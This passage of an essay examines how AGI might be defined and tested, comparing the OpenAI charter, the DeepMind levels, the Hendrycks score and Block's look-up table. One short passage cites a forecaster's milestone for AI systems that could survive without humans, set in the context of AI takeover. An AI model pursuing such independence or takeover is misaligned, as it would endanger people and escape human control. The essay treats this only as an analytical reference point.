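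Their essay also defends capability-only definitions. Some critics say that a system must work in a particular way as well as pass a test. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig reply that passing should be enough, and that if it isn't, people should improve the test. Other critics predict that a certain method will never work, and a system that uses it and passes a well-made test proves them wrong. They blame much of the remaining reluctance on attachment to rival theories, belief in human exceptionalism and worry about the economy. Stephen Downes, who broadly agrees with the essay, calls these three explanations straw men and thinks that scepticism about the tests is the only good objection it raises.

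The 2026 Comment mainly adds depth to the argument. Chen and his co-authors can point to olympiad medals and PhD-level problems, and they argue openly that people and machines deserve equal treatment. But the Comment gives a single yes-or-no answer, which the essay rejects because it calls general intelligence a "multidimensional scorecard".

### Equal evidence for people and machines

The argument depends most on the premise that the same evidence should count for people and machines. No examiner can set every task, so the academics need a reason to infer general intelligence from a limited set of results. They argue, as quoted by Daily Nous, that we don't look inside other people's heads to verify that they understand, but infer it from behaviour, conversation and problem-solving. No single test is decisive, but the evidence accumulates, and they see no reason to treat machines differently.

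The philosopher Tim Maudlin replied in the comments there that we already know a great deal about other people before we test them. He gives the example of fruit in a grocery store, where a quick look is usually enough to tell that something grew on a plant. It would not be enough if the shopper knew that many people had spent a long time making things that look like fruit. Inferring intelligence from behaviour is an inference to the best explanation, which in Maudlin's view has to use all the available information, including the fact that engineers built the machine.

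Maudlin concludes that intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its behaviour. His main support is an imaginary look-up table, which concerns understanding rather than capability. A capability-only definition rules out his conclusion, but his point about background knowledge still applies. A judge who sees a system do some tasks infers that it could do others, and how much the judge can infer depends on the kind of system being tested.

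Passing an exam is stronger evidence of broad ability in a person than in a model. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig acknowledged this in 2023, although they argue that current models qualify as AGI. When a person passes a well-constructed law exam, we assume that they can handle related questions and also have the broad competence that people generally have. We can assume less about a model, because its training is often tuned to the exact types of question on the exam. Chilson and Schwitzgebel make a similar argument about IQ tests, which at best correlate with wider abilities in one species, humans.

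Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite a 1964 report that pigeons trained to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without could also do it with pictures they had never seen. A child who could do this could probably also say what the people were doing, but nobody would infer that about a pigeon. They also cite recent medical research in which models stayed accurate when key inputs were missing, then became unstable after minor changes in the material. A hospital would worry about a doctor who made the right diagnosis without the key information, because the doctor must have relied on something other than reading the case.

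A contributor to Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, a discussion on a philosophy blog, gives a more everyday example. The statistician Gary Smith asked several models to draw a possum and label parts of its body. They drew the animal quite well but placed the labels more or less at random, with "ear" pointing to a foot, for instance. Another contributor, who works on computer vision, blamed the way engineers had added image components to language models and expected the problem to disappear within one to three years. That may well be right, but even a temporary failure of this kind shows that a model can have one ability without the related abilities that would accompany it in a person.

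So the premise about equal evidence needs amending. People and machines should meet the same standard, but a machine has to demonstrate more of its abilities directly, because each success is weaker evidence of its other abilities. This isn't prejudice against machines, since an unfamiliar animal would need the longer examination too.

The four academics don't appear to have published an answer to Maudlin or their other critics. Their best reply is probably the point they already make in the Comment, that models provide far more evidence than we ask of any individual person. How much this helps depends on how varied the evidence is. A tenth olympiad medal adds little evidence beyond the first nine. The range of ordinary work people now give models is more relevant, though nobody grades most of it.

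Salvaggio thinks the evidence is worthless in principle. He argues that engineers design language models to produce the signs by which we recognise thought, so judging the models by those signs is circular. Yet he makes an exception for programming, because code either runs or it doesn't, and a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to distinguish from one that codes. Under a capability-only definition, the exception covers every task with a result that someone can check. His objection remains strong where the judge can rely only on how persuasive the answer is, as in a short conversation.

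### False memories and other errors

The academics also hold models to the same standard as people when answering complaints about hallucination, in which a model presents false information as fact. They say hallucination is becoming less common and wouldn't disqualify the models anyway, because people have false memories, cognitive biases and perceptual illusions, often assert the resulting errors with confidence, and still count as generally intelligent.

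This is a good answer to anyone who demands a machine that never makes mistakes, but most critics have a different complaint. The philosopher Elisa Freschi argued on Daily Nous that "hallucination" is a misleading name for a model picking the wrong statistical correlate, and that the resulting mistakes can be completely unlike human ones. Another commenter added that a philosophy professor can say roughly where their own answers are weak, whereas a model's errors come without a useful warning.

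A study described by Quattrociocchi and colleagues provides some experimental support for this. People and language models rated the reliability of news sources under identical conditions, and their final ratings often agreed. But when the evidence was mixed or incomplete, people frequently lowered their confidence or withheld judgement, while models tended to give confident ratings even if the input explicitly mentioned the uncertainty. The study appeared in 2025, so it provides little evidence about the latest models. Quattrociocchi and colleagues treat the difference as a sign of a different underlying process, but it is also a difference in capability, because being able to assess a source includes knowing when not to answer.

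On Daily Nous, David Duffy defended the models by comparing their faults to neurological deficits, such as the memory loss in Korsakoff's syndrome. He noted that people with these deficits can still be generally intelligent. But doctors call such conditions deficits because the patients have lost abilities that other people have. The comparison supports the claim that models have some general intelligence, but also implies that they may fall short of a typical adult.

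Chilson and Schwitzgebel have a better defence. They expect machine intelligence to be "strange", combining superhuman insight with surprising errors, sometimes within a single field. A blunder that no person would make therefore doesn't by itself show that a system lacks general intelligence. They also caution that excellent performance on one type of task doesn't justify assuming broader abilities. Anyone who excuses a model's blunders because it is so unlike a person therefore can't treat its olympiad medal as evidence of broad ability in the way they would treat a student's.

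One contributor to Leiter Reports accused the academics of lowering their standard when it suits them. The academics don't require models to match specialists in every field, because no person could, but the contributor objected that models have data, memory and energy that no person has. The contributor compared this to firing a projectile from a huge cannon, measuring its path against a bird's, and announcing that we had achieved flight. The comparison doesn't show that resources matter, since an aeroplane burns far more energy than a bird and still flies. A cannonball can't steer, stay up or control where it lands, which is why we don't say it flies as a bird does. If models resemble cannonballs, it must be because they lack abilities, which would have to be established by testing.

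### From "general intelligence" to "AGI"

Steps 1 to 6 are about general intelligence, while the public dispute is about AGI. The blog post *Turing cycles* objects that the academics slip from one term to the other. According to the post, people needed "AGI" as a name for something beyond ordinary AI once marketers were calling every sort of machine learning "AI". Many people now use "AGI" interchangeably with "superintelligence", even though the academics explicitly distinguish the two ideas, and the term makes readers think of Commander Data from *Star Trek*.

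This history is incomplete. Goertzel adopted "AGI" to distinguish broad systems from narrow ones, and the academics are entitled to use the term in that literal sense. The objection is more useful as a warning about headlines, because readers who take AGI to mean superintelligence will think the Comment claims much more than it does.

A more serious shift in meaning concerns how general the intelligence has to be. Chilson and Schwitzgebel borrow a distinction from the philosopher Susan Schneider. In one sense, "general" means the opposite of "narrow", and a being qualifies if it can combine different kinds of information and respond flexibly to new situations. Apes presumably have general intelligence of this sort, even though they are bad at human tasks such as spelling. Schneider's "strict AGI" requires much more, namely that the machine's behaviour be indistinguishable from a normal human's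 on ordinary cognitive tasks.

It is easy to show that current models aren't narrow, but harder to show that their intelligence is as general as a person's, and the phrase in the Comment's title is "human-level intelligence". *Turing cycles* quotes a similar phrase from the Comment's text, "core cognitive abilities at levels comparable to human-level general intelligence". The response in the blog post is that human-level intelligence is a "grab bag" of abilities, so current models can have it in one sense and lack it in another.

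Daniel Story described a related shift in the Comment on Daily Nous. The Comment first defines AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. Later, it responds to critics who say that some of those tasks involve moving a body by calling that requirement anthropocentric. But the opening definition was already anthropocentric, because it took humans as the standard. In the same discussion, Will Conner noticed that the Comment's examples of minds without bodies show at most that such minds would be intelligent, when they needed to show that they would be generally intelligent.

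The academics could meet these objections by keeping to one definition of AGI throughout. If AGI means doing almost all human cognitive tasks, they need a survey of those tasks, and medals in a few subjects are not a substitute. If it means having enough breadth and depth, they can omit the survey but must say how much would be too little.

### Whether a concept without a threshold can be failed

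The academics accept that there is no "bright line" test for general intelligence and that any exact threshold would be arbitrary. They think we can still recognise clear cases, such as people, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which don't. Many useful words work this way. We can tell that a lorryload of sand is a heap and a single grain isn't, even though nobody can say how many grains make a heap.

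A system can therefore fail to qualify because it lacks breadth, like Deep Blue, or depth, like Mitsuku, an older chatbot that Agüera y Arcas and Norvig cited as an example of fooling judges with simple tricks.

Systems between the clear cases are harder to classify. Mental abilities vary in many ways at once, unlike heaps, which vary mainly in how much sand they contain. Chilson and Schwitzgebel imagine sorting all mental tasks into types, weighting each type, and combining a system's results into one score, with a penalty for incompetence at important tasks. One such scheme might give a system a score of 3.56, while an equally plausible one might give it a very different score. A model that wins an olympiad medal but mislabels a possum is better than most people at one task and worse at another, and comparing it with a clear human case doesn't tell us how to weigh the two.

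The philosophers on Leiter Reports disagreed on how to weigh them. In the first reply, Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini wrote that models had reached human-level intelligence more than two years earlier, while the second reply began, "No, of course not."

Feser illustrates the missing limit with a stone. Suppose someone calls a stone intelligent, and a critic objects that it can't speak or reason. Replying that general intelligence needn't copy human thinking wouldn't answer the objection. We would want to know how far a thing can depart from the human pattern before it stops counting as intelligent, and Feser says the academics give no criterion. The stone isn't a counterexample to their definition, because it can do nothing in any of the domains they list. But his complaint is fair when applied to a machine with very uneven abilities.

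In a passage quoted on Leiter Reports, the academics deliberately work from cases, "from Einstein to aliens to oracles", rather than stipulate a definition. Critics can still test a model against their list of domains. A model that solved PhD-level physics problems but couldn't plan a week's meals on a budget would do badly at practical reasoning, which they count as part of breadth. Whether it would fail to qualify as AGI depends on how bad the plans were, how often they went wrong, and whose meal planning the judge compared them with.

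Whether a model counts as AGI can depend on which person it is compared with, even when everybody agrees on what the model does. On his blog, Brian Leiter argued that language models decide legal cases more like law students than like judges, because they learn from written opinions, and judges often leave out the policy judgements and political preferences that really moved them. If he is right, a model falls short of an experienced judge but may still do as well as a law student, and nobody doubts that law students have general intelligence.

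## Writing a definition that a system could fail

Someone who compares a model with a law student instead of an experienced judge has changed one part of the definition, the reference human, and the verdict may change with it. A definition of AGI has five more parts like this. If its writer leaves one open, anyone can fill it in after seeing the results, in whichever way suits them. A definition that a system could fail has to state all six:

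1. The system: a model alone, or an agent with its harness and tools.
2. The tasks: which ones, and who chooses them.
3. The reference human: a median adult, a skilled professional, or the best expert in each field.
4. The level and reliability: how well the system must do a task, and in what share of attempts.
5. The conditions: what tools, time and money the machine and the people may use.
6. The rule for combining results: whether strength at one task can make up for failure at another.

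### The system, the tasks and the people

Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* shows how much a verdict can depend on the choice of system. It declared that GPT-6 Astra met the definition of AGI that the consultancy had published 13 months earlier. One criterion required the system to learn for itself. Astra did this on the ARC benchmark, a set of unfamiliar puzzles, but it needed a special OpenAI harness to manage its memory, and it lost what it had learned when the run ended. By Forrester's account, Astra barely passes this criterion with the harness, so it presumably fails without it.

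Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* recommends testing the whole system, because companies often don't disclose how its components work and testing the bare model reveals little about what people will actually use. The paper concedes that a model's intelligence then depends on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent when handed a calculator. Both options have drawbacks, and anyone claiming that a system is AGI should say whether they tested the whole system or the bare model.

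The choice of tasks can also determine whether a system counts as AGI. A model that labels a possum's foot "ear" might pass a test made up of olympiad problems and law exams, but it would fail if the test included a few drawings to label. The DeepMind researchers want some tasks that people find easy and machines find hard, as well as tasks at the limits of human ability. They also want test-setters to keep the questions private, vary their format, and let an independent party check them, because a system that has already seen the answers can score well without having the ability being tested.

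The choice of reference human matters most for skills that few people have. Suppose 4 per cent of adults can translate from Portuguese, and a machine translates better than 30 per cent of them. Since it also outperforms the 96 per cent who can't translate, it beats about 97 per cent of all adults, but it is well below average among people who can do the job. Benjamin Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, prefers the comparison with skilled people, because employers don't fill most jobs with people picked at random.

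### Level, reliability and conditions

Suppose a task has 20 steps, a mistake at any step ruins the result, and mistakes at different steps are independent. A system that gets each step right with probability $p$ completes the task with probability $p^{20}$, which is about 36 per cent when $p$ is 95 per cent and about 82 per cent when $p$ is 99 per cent. If the definition requires success in at least half of all attempts, the system fails at 95 per cent per step and passes at 99 per cent.

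A harness could turn a model that is right 95 per cent of the time into a system that is right 99 per cent of the time, if it includes a checking program that catches and repairs four in every five mistakes. This calculation is simplified, because an early mistake can make later ones more likely, and some mistakes do no harm.

The number of attempts also matters. A system that succeeds 36 per cent of the time will succeed at least once in ten independent attempts about 99 per cent of the time. A company that shows only the best attempt can therefore say that the system "can do" the task, even though it will usually fail for a customer who tries once. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* warns that repeated attempts at the same task can give very different results, particularly when the task has many steps.

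People make mistakes too, so the comparison should include the human success rate. If a median bookkeeper completes the 20 steps without an error 70 per cent of the time, requiring 82 per cent from a machine means requiring it to do better than the bookkeeper.

Human ability also depends heavily on tools and time. A commenter on Todd's post pointed out that a mathematician is far more capable with pencil and paper than without, and more capable still with the program Mathematica. A test can give humans and AI systems the same tools, as the DeepMind researchers propose, so the commenter went too far in concluding that any standard relative to humans is arbitrary. But the tools can change what the test measures. If everyone can search the internet, a history quiz tests how well they search rather than what they remember.

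Time and cost can by themselves determine whether a system meets a definition. If an agent takes six hours to book a flight, most travellers would say that it had failed, even though the flight is booked. An agent might also write a market report as good as a consultant's but use $9,000 of computing, when the consultant charges $3,000. A definition needs to specify whether price counts.

### Combining the results

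Suppose a system scores 100 per cent on nine abilities and 0 on the tenth. Its average (arithmetic mean) is 90. Its geometric mean, the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together, is 0 because one score is 0, and its minimum is also 0. With a pass mark of 80, the system passes on the average and fails on the other two measures.

A definition can also require a system to pass a minimum number of tasks. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) includes in its table of definitions a 2022 proposal by Gary Marcus that required a single system to succeed at three or more of five tasks, one of them making coffee in a stranger's kitchen. A system could fail two of the tasks completely and still qualify under this rule.

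An average makes sense where strengths can compensate for weaknesses. A student who is poor at history and excellent at physics, for example, may deserve a good overall grade. Averaging makes less sense where one ability depends on another. A pilot who is perfect at take-off, navigation and radio but can't land would average 75 per cent across the four skills, despite being unable to complete a flight safely.

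The minimum is too strict for people, though. A deaf lawyer would score 0 for hearing and therefore 0 overall, and nobody would conclude that she lacks general intelligence. Anyone who uses the minimum first has to decide which abilities are indispensable and defend that choice.

### OpenAI's charter

The charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Such a system may include a harness but must need little supervision. The definition leaves most of the other items open, including what "most" means.

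In a hypothetical economy of 100 workers, 40 work at desks and earn $90,000 a year each, and 60 work in care, building and transport and earn $30,000 each. A machine that outperforms every desk worker but can't do physical work outperforms humans at two-thirds of the work measured by pay, and 40 per cent measured by number of workers. The charter's wording doesn't specify which measure to use, which humans the system must outperform, or whether doing equally good work for less money counts as outperforming them.

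Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, claimed that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI, or at least met the definition in OpenAI's charter. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, replied in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence at the start of 2026. She didn't think the model met OpenAI's definition or Wikipedia's similar one, which requires a machine to match or surpass people at virtually all cognitive tasks. She gave running a vending machine at a profit as an example of something useful that people could do and Opus 4.5 couldn't.

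The vending machine example is better evidence that a system fails Wikipedia's definition than that it fails OpenAI's. Wikipedia's definition requires a system to do virtually all cognitive tasks, so it allows few failures of this kind. OpenAI's requires only "most" valuable work, which a system could do while failing at running vending machines and many other tasks. Cotra makes a stronger argument in a footnote, where she writes that agents surpassed human experts at one-off tasks but succeeded less often at long, open-ended projects, partly because they were poor at learning on the job. If most jobs consist of such projects, a system with this weakness falls short in most jobs.

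Ball and Cotra may disagree because one is counting tasks and the other is counting jobs. Opus 4.5 could outperform humans at most separate tasks, such as writing a program or summarising a contract, but at few whole jobs. I think jobs are the more natural reading, because "highly autonomous" would be an odd requirement for a machine that only had to do one short task at a time.

Todd also thinks current systems fail the charter's definition, but his version is harder to meet because employers would have to prefer the AI to a human for almost any job. A machine that employers preferred for 60 per cent of jobs would meet the charter's standard of "most" but not Todd's "almost any". Todd was writing early in 2026 and Cotra was writing about an even older model, so neither verdict covers Astra.

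### Levels of AGI

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, replaced the yes-or-no question with grades. Their framework, from Google DeepMind, separates performance (depth) from generality (breadth). The performance levels are:

| Level | Name | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No AI | A calculator, for example |
| 1 | Emerging | Equal to an unskilled human or somewhat better |
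| 2 | Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3 | Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| 4 | Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| 5 | Superhuman | Better than all humans |

This is clearer than the charter about the reference human and the level required. Morris and colleagues also grade autonomy on a separate scale, so a system that needs a person to approve every action could still reach the Expert level, whereas the charter would exclude it. According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, one of the framework's six principles is to look at a system's potential, not its deployment. A system that could do a job therefore qualifies even if the law, its price or union opposition prevents its use.

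The framework's main gap is that it lacks a definite list of tasks. *Researchers propose a taxonomy for artificial general intelligence* notes that Morris and colleagues mention linguistic, mathematical, spatial, social and creative tasks, along with learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help, but don't specify the range. Two people could apply the same percentiles to different lists and give the same machine different levels. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, whose criticism appears in *Defining AI Agents*, object that the framework classes systems only as narrow or general, and they propose five levels of generality. Their version would record partial breadth, which is useful for machines with uneven abilities, but it would still need a list of tasks.

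According to Todd, even the framework's 2025 update classifies AI as "emerging AGI" but not "competent AGI". People on either side of the debate over whether AGI exists can quote part of that classification in their favor. Todd thinks the failure to reach Competent matters more, and I agree, because equalling an unskilled person is a very low standard for most work. His reasons for withholding the Competent level include shortcomings in doing work that takes more than a couple of days, navigating websites, and dealing with people who are trying to cheat the system. The 2025 update came out before Astra, so it can't settle whether Astra is Competent.

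*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, whose authors include Morris and others from the first framework, fills in much of what was missing. It divides cognition into ten faculties:

- eight basic ones: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning
- two that combine them: problem solving and social cognition

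The researchers propose giving people and machines the same tasks under the same conditions, then reporting the machine's percentile for each faculty, with no overall average. They say a system that lags behind people in even one faculty can't match the generality of human intelligence.

The 2023 framework compared AI systems with skilled adults, but the 2026 one compares them with a representative sample of adults who have finished at least upper secondary school. A system could easily beat most of that sample at legal reasoning while still doing worse than nearly every lawyer.

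The rule for combining results also makes the standard harder to meet than it looks. One profile the researchers describe is a system that scores above the human median in all ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would meet that standard. Human abilities tend to be correlated, so the real share would be higher, but it must be below half unless every faculty ranks people almost identically. A system could therefore fail this standard while being as capable overall as most people.

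Nobody can fully apply the 2026 framework yet. Its designers say that metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition lack good tests, and the three profiles they show are of hypothetical systems.

### Ten abilities and a score

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To make this measurable, they use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from a century of data on how people's test results correlate. The theory has general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and many narrow abilities at the bottom.

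Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten broad abilities, gave each a weight of 10 per cent, and divided the weight among narrower ones. They describe tasks for each and give examples. A person then judges whether the system can do the tasks, and the points add up to a score out of 100, with 100 per cent signifying AGI. These are the current scores:

| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
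|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The official website for *A Definition of AGI* gives scores for only these two models. Todd guessed that the later GPT-5.4 would do better in a good harness, especially on memory, but he doubted it would reach 100 per cent on every ability.

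The narrow abilities explain some of the odder results. For example, retrieval from long-term memory is worth up to 6 points for fluency and 4 for avoiding hallucinations. Both models earned 4 points for fluency and none for avoiding hallucinations, so their retrieval totals were the same despite two years of progress between them.

Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that equal weights are a choice. Planning gets 1 point out of 100, the same as musical judgement, though planning matters far more in most jobs. If knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics counted for 20 per cent each and the other seven abilities shared the remaining 40, GPT-5's score would rise from 57 to 74. It would reach 100 only under a scheme that ignored every ability except reading, writing and mathematics.

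Another problem is that the pass mark requires more than a degree. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that 100 per cent represents a highly proficient person who has mastered everything in the tests. Many well-educated adults can't keep a beat or draw well, so they would presumably lose points. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* includes this score among existing efforts that lack robust comparisons with human performance. Without such a comparison, we can infer from GPT-5's score of 57 per cent that it had large gaps, but not how far it was below an actual graduate. If typical graduates scored 85, GPT-5 would be 28 points below them rather than 43.

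The method is also in some tension with a capability-only definition. Hendrycks and colleagues want to know whether a system has the underlying ability, so they object to "capability contortions", in which a system uses a strength to hide a weakness, for instance by searching the internet for facts it can't reliably recall. But someone who cares only about what a system can do has no reason to object to a workaround that works. The objection is fair where the workaround fails, which Hendrycks and colleagues think happens when a system has to keep track of weeks of material. A long enough task would expose that failure without any rule against contortions.

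### Fourati's stricter averages

The most detailed criticism of the score is about the averaging. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every essential area, so excellence in one shouldn't hide the absence of another. He replaces the ordinary average with a family of averages. For scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$ and a number $p$, the generalised mean is

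$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

When $p$ is 1, this is the arithmetic mean. As $p$ approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and as $p$ goes to minus infinity it becomes the minimum. Lowering $p$ therefore gives weak abilities more influence.

Fourati applied this to an earlier version of the scores, in which GPT-5 scored 58 per cent. GPT-5's geometric mean was 16 per cent and its harmonic mean ($p = -1$) was 0. He then averaged the results over all values of $p$ from −1 to 1, which gave 24 per cent for GPT-5 and 7 per cent for GPT-4.

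GPT-5 scored 0 for memory storage, so its true geometric mean is 0, not 16 per cent. Fourati got 16 per cent by replacing every zero with one millionth. The result depends heavily on that number, since using one per cent instead gives about 39 per cent, and one trillionth gives about 4 per cent. His 24 per cent is partly affected by the same problem. He defends it by noting that versions of GPT-5 scored between 10 and 18 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, but two percentages on unrelated scales can be close by accident.

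His general point still holds. He also considered a case in which GPT-5's memory storage rose from 0 to 30 per cent and nothing else changed, which would raise the arithmetic mean from 58 to 61. By my calculation, the geometric mean would rise to about 55, from 16 with his floor or from 0 without it. If an absent ability holds back all the others, the larger jump better describes the progress.

Stricter averages also depend on how finely one divides the abilities. Fourati found that GPT-5's score for auditory processing fell from about 60 per cent to nearly 0 when he took the geometric mean of its narrow parts, because it scored nothing for phonetics, rhythm or music. The score of a person who follows speech perfectly but has no ear for music would fall in a similar way. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend the simpler remedy of publishing the whole profile along with the total, warning that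 a system with 90 per cent overall and 0 for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia.

### One invented system under three definitions

Suppose somebody tests an office agent on 200 tasks that come up equally often. On average, a professional needs four hours for each of the 150 short tasks and 100 hours for each of the 50 long ones. The agent does better than the median professional on 140 of the short tasks and 5 of the long ones. It works alone once it has a task, but somebody has to assign each one. It scores 100 per cent on nine of the ten abilities in the Hendrycks score and 0 on the tenth, memory storage.

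| Definition | Reading that favours the agent | Reading that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Yes. It outperforms people at 145 of 200 tasks, or 73 per cent. | No. Those tasks take up only 19 per cent of working hours, and it can't choose its own work. |
| Levels of AGI | Competent. It beats the median skilled adult on a wide range of tasks. | Below Competent. Learning new skills is one of the required tasks, and it retains none. |
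| *A Definition of AGI* | No. It scores 90 per cent, and only 100 signifies AGI. | No, for the same reason. |

The agent is the same in every row. Under the charter, the verdict depends on whether "most" refers to tasks or hours, and on how much independence "highly autonomous" requires. Under Levels of AGI, the level depends on the choice of tasks but not on independence. The Hendrycks score gives a single answer because its designers fixed the abilities, the weights and the pass mark in advance. That doesn't make it the right definition, since someone could reasonably say that an agent scoring 90 per cent counts as AGI, or that one with no lasting memory doesn't come close.

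### Whether models have a general factor

Adding up scores for ten abilities is easier to justify if the abilities are correlated. In people they tend to be, and a common factor, *g*, typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variation in results on different mental tests.

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute looked for a similar factor in language models, treating each model as a person and each benchmark as a test. He used 19 models with results on five benchmarks of general knowledge, mathematics, programming and science. One factor accounted for 90 per cent of the variation. He also cites a study by Ilić and Gignac of 591 models and 12 benchmarks, in which the figure was 66 per cent.

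The factor seems to have weakened. On four of the benchmarks, it explained 92 per cent of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64 per cent among those from September 2024 onwards, when companies began to release models that reason at length before answering. Krakauer suggests that a second factor may now separate long searches for an answer from broad recall. But the later group contained only four models, and he says the data can't confirm the idea.

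Even the 90 per cent figure is less impressive than it sounds. Later models are better than earlier ones at nearly everything, so any group that spans several years will show strong correlations. Companies also train their models on much of the same text and tune them to well-known benchmarks. Ilić and Gignac concluded that the results are better described as achievement than intelligence, because they resemble acquired knowledge and show little sign of the ability to handle new problems.

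A general factor also can't reveal an ability that every model lacks, because it describes differences between models. If they all score 0 on memory storage, there are no differences to describe. It doesn't measure the level of ability either, since a class of pupils could show a strong general factor and all be bad at everything. So models do have something like general intelligence in the psychometric sense, as Krakauer says, but this doesn't make them as general as a person.

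### The case for dropping the word

Some people conclude from this that "Is it AGI?" has no stable answer. There is no complete list of tasks to test, so a system can only be general across a chosen range of tasks. In the invented example, replacing 40 of the long tasks with short ones would greatly improve the agent's results without changing the agent. Todd points out that breadth and depth are both continuous, so any line is ultimately arbitrary, though he thinks the human level is a natural place to draw one. Sam Altman made a similar point in a 2024 interview quoted by Scientific American, saying he no longer thought of AGI as a moment in time.

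Cotra tries to avoid the term AGI. She concedes that existing systems are "pretty general and pretty intelligent", and doesn't find it very interesting to argue with people who call them AGI. She instead uses a milestone she calls a self-sufficient AI population. AI systems would meet it if they could go on making copies of themselves indefinitely after every human suddenly died, which would mean running power stations, mining raw materials, making chips and repairing the robots that do all this. She thinks AI systems might reach this milestone within five years, and more likely than not will within ten.

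She chose this milestone because she studies whether AI could take over the world, and AI systems that killed everyone before they could survive without humans would also destroy themselves. She expects many people who say AGI already exists to find her forecast absurd. If she is right, people who use the word "AGI" disagree greatly about the future, and discussing the milestone instead makes that disagreement clear.

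Todd proposes several milestones for different purposes, including automating computer programming, AI research, and most remote work at no more than the cost of a skilled person. His test for AI research is whether progress would slow down more if a company stopped using its AI than if it fired all its human researchers.

These milestones are more useful than "AGI" for most practical decisions. A government worried about jobs should ask about remote work, and one worried about runaway progress should ask about AI research. But the list still has to be filled in for each milestone. "Automating programming", for example, needs a success rate and a limit on human help. Cotra herself expects an ambiguous period in which people still do a few jobs and nobody can tell whether the machines could work without them.

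Asking instead about milestones such as transforming scientific research also wouldn't settle whether a machine has matched the range of the human mind. A system might transform research and be useless at most other work, so passing that milestone wouldn't make it as general as a person.

Chen and his co-authors give the usual reply that vague terms can still have clear cases. *AGI is here*, a February 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, relies on a low standard. Its writer thinks Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 now qualify as AGI because they meet the expectations the writer would have had in 2018, including novel reasoning, planning and achieving goals. One commenter on the post predicted that even with an agreed definition, people would find a few things the system couldn't do, decide that these weren't very important, and declare the definition met "for most purposes".

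One way to take both sides seriously is to fill in the six items in every way a reasonable person might and see whether the verdict changes. On the Hendrycks score, GPT-5 was clearly not AGI, because it fell short under any weighting that counted its weaker abilities. A machine that reliably matched the median practitioner at every task on every serious list, with the same tools and at the same cost, would clearly be AGI. For anything in between, "it depends what you mean by AGI" is an accurate answer, as long as the speaker also says which item it depends on.

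## Deciding whether understanding can be left out

Even if a definition specifies its system, tasks, reference human, reliability, conditions and scoring rule, a critic could object that a machine meeting it doesn't understand anything. This objection combines two demands, that the right answers come from the right kind of process and that the system grasps what its words mean. A student who passes a physics exam with a stolen answer sheet fails the first. A student who does all the algebra correctly but doesn't know that *m* stands for mass fails the second.

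An examiner can catch the first student by changing the numbers in the questions, but the second will get the changed questions right too. The examiner might catch her by handing her a set of scales, but a critic can always imagine a student who passes that test too and still attaches no meaning to the symbols. So whether a system meets the demand about process affects what it can do, but whether it meets the demand about meaning may not.

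### The look-up table

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, attacked the view that intelligence is simply the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks. His counterexample was an imaginary machine, which works like this:

1. Take every sequence of sentences that someone could type in an hour. English has a finite number of words, so the set is enormous but finite.
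2. Programmers pick out the sequences in which every second sentence is a sensible reply to what came before. To keep the replies consistent, they might imagine what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.
3. They record all these conversations on tape.
4. An interrogator types a sentence. The machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types out its second sentence.
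5. The interrogator answers. The machine keeps only the conversations that match everything so far, picks one and types its next sentence, and so on until the hour is up.

This machine replies sensibly whatever anyone types. If the interrogator teaches it a card game invented that morning and asks for its next move, that conversation is on the tape too. But the machine only matches strings of letters, and Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". Any wit in its replies belongs to the programmers. Block compares it to a man who appears to play brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once but is only relaying each one's moves to the other.

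Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing behind it, but not that a machine must think as people do. He imagines Martians who contribute to our journals and make films we enjoy, but whose psychology is very different from ours, and he thinks it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent. His argument rules out only one kind of process, so critics who use it against language models have to show that the models are more like the tape than like the Martians.

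### What the size of the table settles

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000 possibilities at each position in a conversation, so the number of possible conversations of 1,000 tokens is

$$100{,}000^{1{,}000} = (10^5)^{1{,}000} = 10^{5{,}000}$$

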